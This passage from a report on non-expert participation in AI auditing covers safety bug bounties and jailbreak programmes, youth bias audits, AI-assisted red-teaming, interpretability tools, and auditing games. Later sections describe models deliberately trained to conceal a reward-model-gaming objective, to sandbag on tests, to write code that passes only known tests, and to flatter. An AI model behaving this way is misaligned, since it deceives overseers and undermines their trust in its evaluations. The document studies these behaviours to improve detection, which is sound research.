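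Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge the burden and explain why they impose it. People who submitted only examples of mistakes could pick a few unlucky cases that do not reflect a pattern. If they submitted only a group, it might be one on which no model can do better, such as blurred photographs in a face-recognition system. To reduce the burden, they suggest that the carer could mark cases that looked wrong, and software would try to learn a rule for the group and then train a model for it. They say this could open a bounty to people with no expertise in machine learning, but neither competition tested it with such people.

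Some evidence suggests that human knowledge would still be useful. In the trial with 83 students, teams that combined their own exploration of the data with automated methods reduced error more than teams that relied on algorithms alone. However, all the students had at least some programming experience.

Better software would not help with biases that can't be detected from the data. If the dataset contains too few members of a group, or lacks the information needed to predict well for them, nobody can submit a successful entry. The same is true if the recorded answers are unfair. A model that perfectly predicts which applicants a prejudiced manager hired has no error for a bounty hunter to correct. The organiser can at least use persistent high error for a group to decide where to collect better data.

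### Safety bounties at AI companies

Companies that develop chatbots and agents now run bounties mainly for safety flaws. How each programme treats jailbreaks matters a lot. Jailbreaks are inputs that get a model to do something it is supposed to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across a range of forbidden requests.

OpenAI launched its public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). It pays for reports of text from an attacker taking control of a user's agent, other harmful actions by OpenAI's agents, leaks of the company's confidential information, and ways around its account restrictions. The program excludes jailbreaks, and OpenAI gives the example of one that makes a model use rude language or supply information anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a clear remedy.

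OpenAI has a separate programme for biology that pays specifically for universal jailbreaks. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical safety. In July 2026, OpenAI turned a temporary bounty on GPT-5.5 into a permanent private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and raised the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000.

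The terms for Anthropic and Google in the table come from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critique published on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2026.

| Programme | What it pays for | Treatment of jailbreaks | Top reward | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks, evasion of account controls | Excluded | $7,500 (reported) | Public |
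| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks on set biology questions | Required | $50,000 | By application, with a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic | New jailbreak techniques that work on set biology questions | Required | $35,000 | By application or invitation, with a non-disclosure agreement |
| Google | Harmful actions by its AI systems, leaks of users' data, theft of a model | Excluded | $20,000 | Public |

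The $7,500 figure comes from a news summary, *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, so it is less certain than the others. Google also excludes false statements by its models and pays more for flaws in its most important products.

These programmes have grown quickly. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in August 2024 and up to $25,000 in May 2025. In a 2025 comparison of seven companies, the Future of Life Institute listed no such bounty at DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI, and said Meta's covered only privacy and security.

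OpenAI's ordinary security bounty is a separate programme. It covers flaws such as a bug that exposes other people's accounts, but not reports that a chatbot gave dangerous advice. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised the programme's rewards in November 2026. The highest basic reward stayed at $100,000, but bonuses can now bring the total to $172,000.

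Non-experts are at a disadvantage in these programmes. Rewording a request until a chatbot complies takes persistence more than training, but the public programmes don't pay for it, and the programmes that do select their participants. OpenAI asks applicants to its biology programme for their affiliation and experience, and Anthropic accepts only people who can show relevant past work. Lay people can enter the public programmes, but finding and demonstrating the flaws those programmes cover usually takes some technical knowledge.

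### The June 2026 critique

The critique argues that the companies' programmes are too narrow. It reports that OpenAI's public safety bounty had rewarded only six reports, with an average payment of $250 over the previous three months. It also objects that OpenAI does not publish which reports it accepts or rejects, or why. It criticises closed admission in the biology bounties, not in the public programme.

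OpenAI's announcements confirm that the biology programme requires an application and a non-disclosure agreement. The payment figures are harder to confirm because they come from Bugcrowd, which hosts the bounty, and the closest independent report is from shortly after the launch, when DIGIT found two rewards averaging $500. DIGIT's finding is consistent with six rewards by June but doesn't prove the later figures. If the later figures are right, every payment in those three months was the minimum, because $250 is also the smallest reward.

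The critique dates the programme's start to July 2025, eight months before OpenAI's announcement. The programme may have run privately first. OpenAI's announcement calls it "public" and mentions earlier private campaigns, and two rewards within days of opening would be quick for a new programme. But OpenAI doesn't say when any private phase began. The start date matters because six rewards in about three months is a modest start, while six in eleven months suggests that very few reports qualify.

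The critique's preferred explanation for the few, small rewards is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but it also suggests that few people may know about the bounty or that the company may be trying to pay as little as possible. OpenAI's ordinary security bounty had rewarded more than 400 reports since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*, and DIGIT gives its average payment in early 2026 as about $591. A low average is therefore normal even in a programme with a very high maximum reward, but six rewards is still a small number.

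The critique also objects to a rule that flaws must be reproducible at least half the time. OpenAI's announcement states this rule only for attacks in which outside text hijacks an agent or extracts a user's data. The terms quoted in the critique allow less reliable results if the impact is high and the researcher can show they were not a fluke.

Even in its narrower form, the rule leaves out serious flaws. An attack that works 5% of the time, aimed at 10,000 agents, would still hijack about 500 of them. But rare failures take many trials to verify. If an attack worked half the time before a repair, five failed attempts afterwards are good evidence that the repair helped, because an unrepaired system would resist all five only about 3% of the time. If the attack worked 5% of the time, engineers would need 59 failed attempts in a row to bring that probability below 5%. A better rule might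 consider the success rate together with the harm, and require more trials when the rate is low.

Companies also have good reasons to exclude most jailbreaks from a public bounty. OpenAI's terms, as quoted in the critique, describe such problems as "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". An engineer can fix a flaw in an account system, but blocking one wording of a request may leave countless others that work. Paying for each of them could use up the budget without making the model much safer. This argument is weakest for the most dangerous information, where a single successful jailbreak could matter, and the companies acknowledge this by paying for biology jailbreaks in private.

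### Triage and duplicates

Staff triage every report by checking whether it falls within the rules, trying to reproduce the behaviour, looking for earlier reports of the same flaw and judging how serious it is, before passing it to someone who can fix it. At OpenAI, the safety and security bounty teams share this work and can move a report from one programme to the other. This helps newcomers who can't tell whether they have found a safety flaw or a security flaw.

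Larger rewards bring more reports, but many of the extra ones are mistaken, as Kucenko and colleagues note. The critique suggests using language models to grade the reports. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports are valid, and a grading model passes 90% of the valid ones and 10% of the others. Staff would have to read 140 reports instead of 1,000, 45 of them valid. The five valid reports that the model rejected might well describe unusual harms and come from people who don't write like security researchers, so staff should also read a random sample of the rejected reports.

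Bug bounties generally pay only the first person to report a flaw. This stops people from collecting money for copying, but people who find a flaw on their own may also earn nothing. If ten people independently find a flaw worth $250 and each is equally likely to be first, each earns $25 on average. It is also unclear what counts as a duplicate in a language model, since prompts with no words in common may exploit the same weakness and similar prompts may work for different reasons.

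Duplicate reports of bias can be useful evidence. Twitter received several entries that described similar harms. A second, independent report suggests that the first wasn't a fluke, and 50 reports from one community help show who is affected. An organiser could pay the first reporter in full and give later ones a small sum for confirming the problem.

Many companies leave part of this work to a platform such as Bugcrowd or HackerOne. These platforms have experienced staff and can mediate payment disputes. But the companies are the platform's customers, and the Algorithmic Justice League warns that the platform may put their interests first or suppress findings.

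### Confidentiality agreements and safe harbour

Bounties differ in whether and when participants may publish their findings. Twitter let entrants publish after a set time without asking permission. Under coordinated disclosure, the company and the finder agree on when to publish, usually after the problem is fixed. A non-disclosure agreement can prevent publication altogether.

Secrecy is well justified in the biology programmes, because publishing a working universal jailbreak would give it to anyone who wanted to misuse it. But it can also stop participants from warning the public, as in Gray Swan's private arenas. The companies could reduce this problem without revealing prompts by publishing how many reports they received, how many they accepted, how serious those were and how long the repairs took. The critique also recommends publishing examples of accepted and rejected reports, which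 would help newcomers judge whether an idea is worth pursuing.

If people test a model without an invitation, the company may close their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms of service. A safe harbour is a promise not to do this to people who test in good faith and follow published rules. A company can offer this protection without paying for reports. A 2024 copy of the terms for OpenAI's security bounty says that reports about a model's behaviour earn no reward, but that research on such behaviour is protected if it follows the policy.

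*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) calls on AI companies to make a legal commitment that protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits and a technical one that protects them from losing their accounts. Losing an account is the more immediate threat, because someone testing for dangerous answers looks much like someone seeking them. To tell the two apart, a company could let universities or non-profits vouch for researchers, or offer a fair appeal to people whose accounts it has closed. The appeal matters more for non-experts, who seldom have an institution to vouch for them. A company's promise also can't bind anyone else, such as the owner of a website that an AI agent damages during a test.

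*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for describing flaws, disclosure programmes that accept a much wider range of problems, and a shared system for sending each report to everyone it concerns. The shared system is necessary because a flaw in one company's model may also exist in its competitors' models and in products built on them. At present, a user who finds that a chatbot gives dangerous advice about infant feeding can tell the company that runs it, but other companies may never hear about it.

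A standard form would also help people who don't know what engineers need. It could have fields for which product they used, when, what they typed, what came back, how often it happened and who could be hurt. The practitioners who reviewed the WeAudit reports wanted much of the same information. But a shared system would need its own triage and funding, and strict rules about who can read reports, since a collection of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to attackers.

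## Training and tools for newcomers

A standard form can help people report a flaw once they find one. How much they need to learn to find one depends on the task.

| Task | What a newcomer has to learn | Rough time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a picture fits an explanation | The wording of the question | Minutes |
| Looking for failures in a chatbot | What counts as a failure, with an example or two | Under an hour |
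| Auditing an image filter for bias | Forming a hypothesis, choosing inputs, recording and counting results | 8 to 30 hours |
| Testing the label on a feature | What features and activations are, and how to design a fair test | A day or two |
| Testing a circuit | Programming, some mathematics and ways of changing a model's internals | Months |

The times for chatbots and image filters are based on studies of students and teenagers. The others are estimates, and the last one is for a newcomer who can't yet program.

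### Teaching teenagers to audit

Luis Morales-Navarro's team has run a series of auditing workshops for teenagers in an after-school science programme in the north-eastern United States. *Youth as Peer Auditors* (Morales-Navarro, Kafai and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-week workshop in which 13 teenagers aged 14 and 15 built applications around classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. They then tested each other's projects, moving to a new one every five minutes and noting whether each result was what they expected. In interviews afterwards, all 13 identified biases in example systems and suggested problems in the data or design that might have caused them. They had improved since their first interviews, but the study had no untrained group for comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing similar tasks twice.

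In the team's first workshops on TikTok filters, which alter a user's picture, teenagers looked for moments when a filter went wrong and often drew conclusions from unsystematic tests. The team later taught a more formal method. *Learning About Algorithm Auditing in Five Steps*, by Morales-Navarro, Kafai and colleagues (2024), divides the procedure used by professional auditors into five steps and gives learners support with each one.

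| Step | Time | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Form a hypothesis | 1.5 hours | Examples, and time to play with the filter |
| Choose inputs | 2 hours | A chart with two axes, to fill with at least 30 pictures |
| Run the tests | 2 hours | A table for inputs, outputs and notes |
| Analyse the results | 1 hour | Suggestions, such as calculating percentages |
| Report them | 1 hour | Possible audiences and examples of earlier reports |

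One pair audited a filter that other participants had designed to give people red hair and red clothes. While playing with it, they noticed that it seemed to turn everyone into a woman. To test this, they chose 33 pictures of people with a range of skin tones and arranged them by gender and hair length. Every output looked female. This evidence is convincing because most of the people in the original pictures were not women. However, the pair's percentages for male, female and non-binary people mistakenly add up to 120%. The researchers chose this pair as the most promising example, so other pairs probably did less well.

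### An audit of 1,200 pictures

In *Learning AI Auditing*, Morales-Navarro, Gan and colleagues (2025) report on a larger audit by 14 teenagers who spent 28 hours on auditing activities over two weeks. All had already attended a four-hour workshop. In the first week, each small group ran about 30 tests on other participants' filters, too few to support firm conclusions. In the second week, the teenagers worked together to audit the image model in Effect House, TikTok's software for designing filters.

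One participant had tried two prompts on a picture of a Black woman. "Tennis player" turned her into a white woman and "basketball player" turned her into a Black man. The group decided to test whether the model reinforced stereotypes of gender and race in different occupations. They combined 25 occupations, four prompts for each (such as "a tired carpenter") and 12 photographs, for a total of 1,200 tests.

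The teenagers then split into six small groups and analysed 13 of the occupations. The researchers coded all 1,200 pictures themselves to check the results.

| Finding about the output pictures | Teenagers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenters who looked like men | 91.7% | 94% |
| Rappers who looked masculine | 96% | 96% |
| Rappers with facial hair | 95% | 100% |
| Fast-food workers who looked feminine | 80% | 75% |
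| Priests who looked like men | 100% | 83% |

Each occupation had 48 pictures. If the teenagers counted all of them, the two figures differ by about one picture for carpenters and about eight for priests. Both analyses concluded that the model made people look more masculine in some occupations and more feminine in others.

The researchers used the same pictures as the teenagers, so this comparison tests the teenagers' counting but not their audit design. An independent expert audit might have chosen other photographs or settings. One participant reran some tests with the prompt at full strength and saw gender changes that had not appeared at the group's setting, so the percentages may apply only to that setting. The researchers' own coding was also uncertain. When three of them judged changes in skin tone and exaggerated gender features, they agreed on only about half the pictures. They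 switched to broader questions, such as whether the person appeared to be of a different race, and agreed on just over 80%.

Some teenagers noticed a similar difficulty. One group decided that "older" was too subjective and counted wrinkles and grey hair instead, which other people can check more easily. But the group also reported that every fast-food worker had smooth skin and treated this as a sign that the model made people look younger. The researchers found that the model had removed wrinkles in only 12.5% of those pictures, so most of the people probably had smooth skin in the original photographs too. Beginners can easily make this mistake if they count a feature in the outputs but not in the inputs.

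Five of the six groups of teenagers also reported changes in age, although the audit's hypothesis did not cover age and the researchers say professional audits seldom examine it. The researchers judged that signs of age changed in about 47% of the pictures, compared with 13% for apparent race, one of the effects the teenagers had set out to test.

Adults helped throughout. They combined the participants' ideas into one hypothesis, supplied the photographs and built the spreadsheet for recording results, so the study doesn't show that teenagers could run such an audit alone. Teenagers may need less help exploring a system. Fields, Kafai and colleagues (2026) observed high-school students testing TikTok filters rapidly and extensively as part of their everyday use. Training probably helps most by teaching them to plan comparisons, keep records and count.

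### Auditing with AI assistants

Another way to help newcomers is to have AI agents do part of the work. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* with a system called Human-Agent Audit Collaboration (HAAC), which builds on the stages of WeAudit. One agent suggests messages to send to the AI system under audit. Another reads the conversation and flags possible failures, and a third drafts the report. The person decides which messages to send, whether each flagged failure is real and what to submit.

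The audited system was a simulated shopping assistant. In one example, the first agent suggested posing as a customer whose mother can't afford her diabetes medication and asking which supplements she could take instead. The assistant's failures included unsafe recommendations, invented product details and suggestions that ignored the customer's budget.

The participants were 71 students from one university course, with backgrounds ranging from computer science to public policy and business. Most had no red-teaming experience. After a demonstration, each student audited the assistant for 12 minutes with the agents' help and 12 minutes without it. About half used the agents first, so practice should have affected the two conditions about equally.

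| Result | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 248 | 310 |
| Successes | 11 (4.4%) | 51 (16.5%) |
| Average of the students' success rates | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Product categories per student | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Types of attack per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Attempts rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

Of the 71 students, 30 had a higher success rate with help, six had a lower one, and 35 found nothing with or without it. Those 35 didn't necessarily lack the ability, because students averaged only about eight attempts each. If all 71 had been equally skilled, each making three or four attempts without help at a 4.4% success rate and four or five with help at 16.5%, about 28 would still have found nothing by chance.

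### Why the higher success rate may mislead

An attempt counted as a success if the student concluded that the assistant had failed, and nobody checked these conclusions independently. The agents may have helped students cause or notice failures, but they may also have made students more willing to call an acceptable answer a failure. Park and colleagues suggest that future studies have experts judge the conversations without knowing which involved AI help.

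The agents probably influenced the students' judgements. The second agent flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted attempts, and in those the student chose the same failure category as the agent 96% of the time and the same severity rating 81% of the time. Students rated 133 assisted attempts as high or critical in severity but counted only 51 assisted attempts as successes, so at least 82 received a serious rating without being counted as successes. This is hard to explain unless many students accepted the agent's rating without much thought. Students also submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports unchanged.

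The messages that students wrote themselves also succeeded more often when the agents were available (12.9%) than when they were not (4.4%). Students may have learned from the suggestions, and some said they had. But the agent that flagged failures also read these conversations, so students may just have judged them differently. The agents' own messages succeeded 19.1% of the time, which was not significantly better than the students' 12.9%.

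The agents helped individual students explore more widely, although much of this probably came from making more attempts. Students covered about 0.7 product categories per attempt with or without the agents. As a group, students without help tried every type of attack and found every type of failure at least once, so the agents spread ideas to more people but did not add new types of attack.

Of the 71 students, 33 used only suggested messages, 21 used none and 17 mixed them with their own. In the survey afterwards, 24 said the suggestions gave them ideas they might not have had, but six described anchoring, meaning that the suggestions limited what they tried next. One wondered whether seeing examples early "might have constrained my thought process". Anchoring is a particular problem in audits by non-experts, whose main advantage is that they notice different things. The agents and the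 shopping assistant ran on the same family of models, Gemini 2.5, so the agents may also have shared the assistant's blind spots. A simple precaution would be to let people try their own ideas and record their own verdicts before showing them the agents' versions.

### What practitioners needed before acting

Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI systems in online retail. Each tried the tool and examined the students' reports on a dashboard, where a fourth agent had grouped the reports by type of attack, type of failure and product. The students had mostly sent single messages, but the researchers had extended the tool to longer conversations before the practitioners tried it.

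The practitioners wanted to know who had taken part, how often each kind of failure occurred, and how many attempts had failed. They also wanted to replay a successful attack after a repair, which requires a record of the exact messages and the version of every system involved. One asked whether the failures came from the model itself or from a missing filter around it, since each would need a different repair.

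They disagreed on what to fix first. One would escalate privacy and fairness problems no matter how rare they were, another started with the most common failures, and a third put severity before frequency. A dashboard that ranks reports only one way would therefore suit some teams badly.

The practitioners also wanted evidence about the auditing agents, such as whether their attacks were up to date and varied enough. If the number of reported failures falls after a repair, the assistant may have improved, or the agent that flags failures may have become worse at detecting them. Four people from one industry can't represent practitioners in general, but this problem will arise wherever AI agents help with repeated audits.

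### Examining a model's internals in a browser

Neuronpedia's game, in which newcomers wrote explanations of a model's internals, has closed, but the current site lets them do more. They can search for features by topic and read the passages that activate each one. They can also steer a model by raising or lowering a feature's activation while the model writes, then compare the result with its usual answer. Studying a feature's effect on the output this way normally requires white-box access, but the site runs the model and makes the change for the visitor.

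Neuronpedia also offers Circuit Tracer, a tool that draws a graph of the features involved in producing a particular word and how they influence one another. For example, if a model completes "The capital of the country north of Spain is" with "Paris", the graph might show a feature for France between the features for Spain and Paris. That would suggest that the model worked out the country before the city.

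Visitors don't have to train their own sparse autoencoders, because researchers have already published sets of features. Gemma Scope 2, from Google DeepMind, covers the company's Gemma 3 models. It also includes transcoders, networks that imitate part of a model's computation using a few features at a time. *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post by Lin and Chanin (2026) on Neuronpedia's blog, lists new sets for eight Qwen and Olmo models. Each set covers only one layer near the middle of the model, so a visitor who finds no feature for a concept can't conclude that the model lacks that concept.

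The site's code is also open, so people can run a copy with their own features. Programming is becoming less of an obstacle. Lin reports that a coding agent built a new steering app from Neuronpedia's components after a single prompt, with no corrections. The person using such an app still has to judge whether its results are meaningful.

### Tools that put activations into words

A list of features still takes work to interpret. As Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) puts it, the outputs of earlier tools "don't speak for themselves". A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead turns an activation into a passage of ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), who introduced the method, train two language models together. The first describes a list of activations, a, in words. The second reads only the description and tries to rebuild the list:

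a → description → â

Training rewards the two models for making â close to a. The description therefore has to carry information about the activations, but the reward does not require every sentence in it to be true. The models could also come to rely on wording that means something different to a human reader.

The demonstration on Neuronpedia requires no programming. Visitors choose Llama 70B or Gemma 27B, load a scenario such as planning a poem or keeping a secret word, and select a token to see a description of its activations. They can also edit the model's reply, as Lin and Chanin do when they change "cat" to "dog" and read the description for the new word. Such edits help test the descriptions, because one that stays the same after an important change is probably not based on the activations. Lin and Chanin warn that NLAs can confabulate, or produce incorrect explanations, and ask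 for better tests of their reliability.

An activation oracle answers a question about activations instead of describing them freely. For example, a user might ask whether a model is hiding a secret word. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training oracles for four models on about a million examples. Training took fairly little compute, at 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor for Qwen3-8B and 90 hours on a newer one for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B.

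Oracles are easy to use, but their answers are hard to check. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), oracles answer in plain sentences that give no sign of how certain they are, and they often answer even when their confidence is low. The same paper cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle may reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that. For example, if someone in the text says "I'm furious" and the oracle reports anger, a user could have learned the same thing by reading the text. Users can check for this by giving the text to an ordinary chatbot and asking the same question. If the chatbot gives the same answer, the oracle may have added nothing.

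A negative answer is weak evidence too. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles can develop blind spots for particular concepts after further training. When an oracle answers that a model has no hidden goal, the user can't tell whether that is true or the oracle failed to report the goal.

### Testing one label

Suppose a beginner searches Neuronpedia for "apology" and finds a feature labelled "apologies". The passages that activate the feature most strongly all contain apologies. It would be a mistake to accept the label on that evidence alone, because a language model probably wrote it after reading the same passages.

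The beginner should write some new sentences, predict the activation for each one and only then look at the results. These numbers are invented.

| Sentence | Prediction from the label | Highest activation |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry I broke your cup." | High | 9 |
| "Thanks for mending the cup." | Zero | 0 |
| "I was wrong to shout, and I regret it." | High | 0 |
| "The garden was in a sorry state." | Zero | 7 |

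The first two sentences support the label, and a beginner who tried only those would have accepted it. The other two show that the feature responds to the word "sorry", whether or not anyone is apologising. Good test sentences distinguish the label from the most likely alternative explanation, so the beginner has to think of that explanation before writing them.

The next step is to find out what the feature does. The beginner raises its activation and asks when the library closes, and the model apologises before answering. This doesn't show that the feature normally makes the model apologise, because many features can distort an answer when pushed hard enough, and the model may have apologised by chance. The beginner should generate several answers and compare them with answers produced by pushing unrelated features equally hard. A more direct test is to lower the feature's activation on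 a question that usually gets an apology. If the model still apologises, the apology doesn't depend on this feature alone.

A circuit graph may then suggest how the feature influences the answer. The graph covers one prompt and relies on an approximation of the model, though beginners can easily read it as a complete account of how the model apologises. They should use it to predict, for example, which word will become less likely if they switch the feature off, and then test that prediction. Showing that the same circuit works across hundreds of prompts usually requires programming, and newcomers spend much of their months of training learning to design and run such experiments.

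### From beginner to contributor

Hackathons, in which small teams complete a project in a few days, let people try interpretability research before committing to it. *We Discovered An Neuron*, a well-known 2023 hackathon entry submitted by clementneo, identified a single neuron in GPT-2 Large that helps the model predict the word "an". Two people completed the project over a weekend, and it won the judges' first prize.

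The most convincing part used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Suppose one sentence should continue with "an apple" and another with "a pear". The researcher runs the model on both, copies one neuron's activation from the first run into the second, and checks whether "an" becomes more likely. If it does, the neuron affects the prediction and isn't merely active when the model predicts "an".

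The judges' comments also show mistakes that a short project can make. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, considered the other experiments weaker. The team had reversed the sign of the neuron's activation and called this ablation, which normally means setting the activation to zero. Nanda recommended replacing the activation with an average or random value, because reversing it could disrupt the model in other ways. He also objected that the summary understated the result by saying that the neuron "encodes for" the word "an". That sounds as if the neuron is active on "an", but the team had found that it predicts "an".

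When they made their discovery, Joseph Miller was already an engineer in AI alignment research and Clement Neo was a third-year undergraduate, so they were not beginners in the sense that Galaxy Zoo's volunteers were. They used TransformerLens, a programming library for examining and changing a model's activations. Their success shows that people with relevant skills can make a small discovery quickly, but it is little evidence of what people who can't program could do.

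Courses take longer and are more thorough. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a full-time programme in London that lasts several weeks and publishes its exercises online. Participants need to know some Python and mathematics before they start. They learn to build language models and investigate their circuits, so those who complete the course no longer fit the definition of a non-expert.

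Lin and Chanin also invite people without "a ton of experience" to contribute to Neuronpedia. Their suggestions include designing tests for NLAs, improving the training code and writing up experiments on feature labels. They ask contributors not to paste a task into a coding agent and submit whatever it produces. Most of these tasks still require programming or experience designing experiments.

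## How non-experts compare with specialists and automated auditors

Someone who labels a neuron describes when it is active. Specialists also test whether a component affects the network's output by changing the component and measuring what happens. Sharkey and colleagues say that people understand a network's decision-making if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. An accurate label alone doesn't meet that standard.

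### Switching a feature off

To ablate (switch off) a feature found with a sparse autoencoder, a researcher runs the model on an input, subtracts that feature's contribution from the activations and lets the remaining layers continue as usual:

x′ = x − fₖdₖ

As before, x is the list of activations, and fₖdₖ is feature k's direction multiplied by its strength.

In a hypothetical example, an employer uses a model to choose which applicants to interview. The model selects 50% of applicants, but only 30% when the same CVs include a two-year career break. Two of the model's features, A and B, are active on almost exactly the same lines of those CVs, and volunteers have labelled both "career breaks". A researcher switches off one feature at a time.

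| Feature switched off | Invited, with a career break | Invited, without one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 50% |
| A | 31% | 50% |
| B | 47% | 50% |
| An unrelated feature | 30% | 50% |

Switching off A closes 1 of the 20 percentage points in the gap (5%), while switching off B closes 17 (85%). Both labels are correct, but only B has much effect on the decision. The unrelated feature is a control. If switching it off had also raised the rate to 47%, the researcher would have learned only that damaging the model raises the rate.

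Ablation can also miss a cause. If either of two features is enough to lower the invitation rate to 30%, switching off only one leaves the rate there, and a researcher who tests them separately will wrongly conclude that neither matters. Neuronpedia already lets visitors turn down a feature without programming, so the harder part is knowing which controls and combinations to try.

### Anthropic's auditing game

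In an auditing game, one team gives a model a flaw and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to write answers that reward models would score highly, even when the scores were mistaken. Reward models score answers during training in place of human judges. Anthropic also trained the model to conceal this objective. One symptom was recommending bottled water too often.

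Four teams of researchers investigated the model. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the three teams that had its weights and samples of its training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. The United Nations University credits sparse autoencoders with much of the success. The autoencoders revealed features related to the biases of reward models, which led auditors to training documents about those biases that searching by meaning had sometimes missed.

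All the teams consisted of researchers, so the fourth team's failure probably had more to do with access than with skill. But a single failure is weak evidence. Even if access made no difference, the one team that failed would have had a one in four chance of being the team without access. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, and the training data may have helped them more. No team of non-experts took part, so the game doesn't show whether non-experts could have found the objective with the same access.

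Later work somewhat supports the importance of access. Simple black-box methods again failed to uncover the objective in Anthropic's open replication of the model. One feature, related to reinforcement learning (training by reward), was active when the model exploited the biases. Nobody ran an auditing game with the replica, so it is unclear whether finding that feature would have led auditors to the objective.

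Specialists can also fail, even with more access. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some of which would sandbag, or deliberately perform below their ability on tests, under certain conditions. The auditing team had 160 person-hours for the first phase of the main game and 80 for the second, in which it could also train the models. The paper reports that the auditing team could not reliably distinguish the sandbagging models from the harmless ones.

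Black-box tests failed because the sandbagging models imitated a weaker model well. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, were more promising but could also give misleading results. The UK's AI Security Institute, which ran the game, calls probes and sparse autoencoders useful but fragile. Training a model on the test tasks removed sandbagging effectively but detected it less well. Outside testers often can't train the models they examine.

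### Automated investigators

Expert auditors are scarce, and they can't replay a game once they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh each time. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that could chat with the model from the company's game, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the hidden objective in only 13% of attempts. Among other weaknesses, it tended to fixate on an early guess. When another agent combined the findings of many parallel runs, the success rate rose to 42%.

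Pooling helps because different runs follow different leads. If ten independent runs each succeed 13% of the time, at least one will succeed about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰), but the investigator still has to recognise which answer is right. The 42% figure may be too optimistic because Anthropic developed the agent on the same game it used for the test.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test with 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, or praise reserved for Anthropic's researchers. The team taught the behaviours by training models on either example conversations or documents that described the behaviour, then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

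An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each version and made ten guesses. The agent succeeded if another language model judged that at least one guess matched the hidden behaviour. With 13 sets of tools and 16 attempts per model for each set, the full comparison required more than 11,000 audits, more than any group of human experts could repeat.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
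|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the model's answer, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of audits by another agent, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, but they need an interface that lets the user bypass the usual conversation format, which ordinary chat windows don't allow. When the agent had to write its own prompts for these tools, the tools did no better than chat. The improvement came from a second language model that supplied a wide range of prompts. No crowd took part, but this gives some indirect support for having many people try different things.

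Tools that use the model's internals gave mixed results. For models that learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they made results slightly worse. In one case, the agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation once in 16 attempts with chat alone and eight times with a sparse autoencoder. But it found it 15 times when it could supply the start of the model's answer.

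Sheshadri and colleagues also found that useful evidence often didn't lead to a correct guess. One model cheated by writing programs that passed only the known tests. The autoencoder showed features about the format of programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Summaries from Petri directly described another model's growing enthusiasm, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

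The benchmark is a limited basis for comparing the agent with people. Every model in it has a hidden behaviour, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, since somebody acting on the result would have to check up to nine wrong ones. And researchers implanted the behaviours through narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than a flaw that develops during ordinary training.

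### Petri and its successors

Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025, searches for bad behaviour without being told that a model has a particular flaw. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes how it works. An auditor model receives a short "seed" instruction about what to test, then creates a situation and plays it out with the model under audit over many turns. The auditor can also go back and try another approach. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript. Petri 2.0, released in 2026, included 181 seeds.

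The seeds determine much of what Petri finds. AuditBench used an earlier version of Petri with a default set that mostly tested opportunities for serious sabotage. With Petri's summaries, the agent identified models that gave in to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17 with chat alone. But for models with a hidden concern for animal welfare, its successes fell from 60 to 37. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them tested ideas taken from Petri. Some students who audited with AI help said their own search had narrowed in a similar way.

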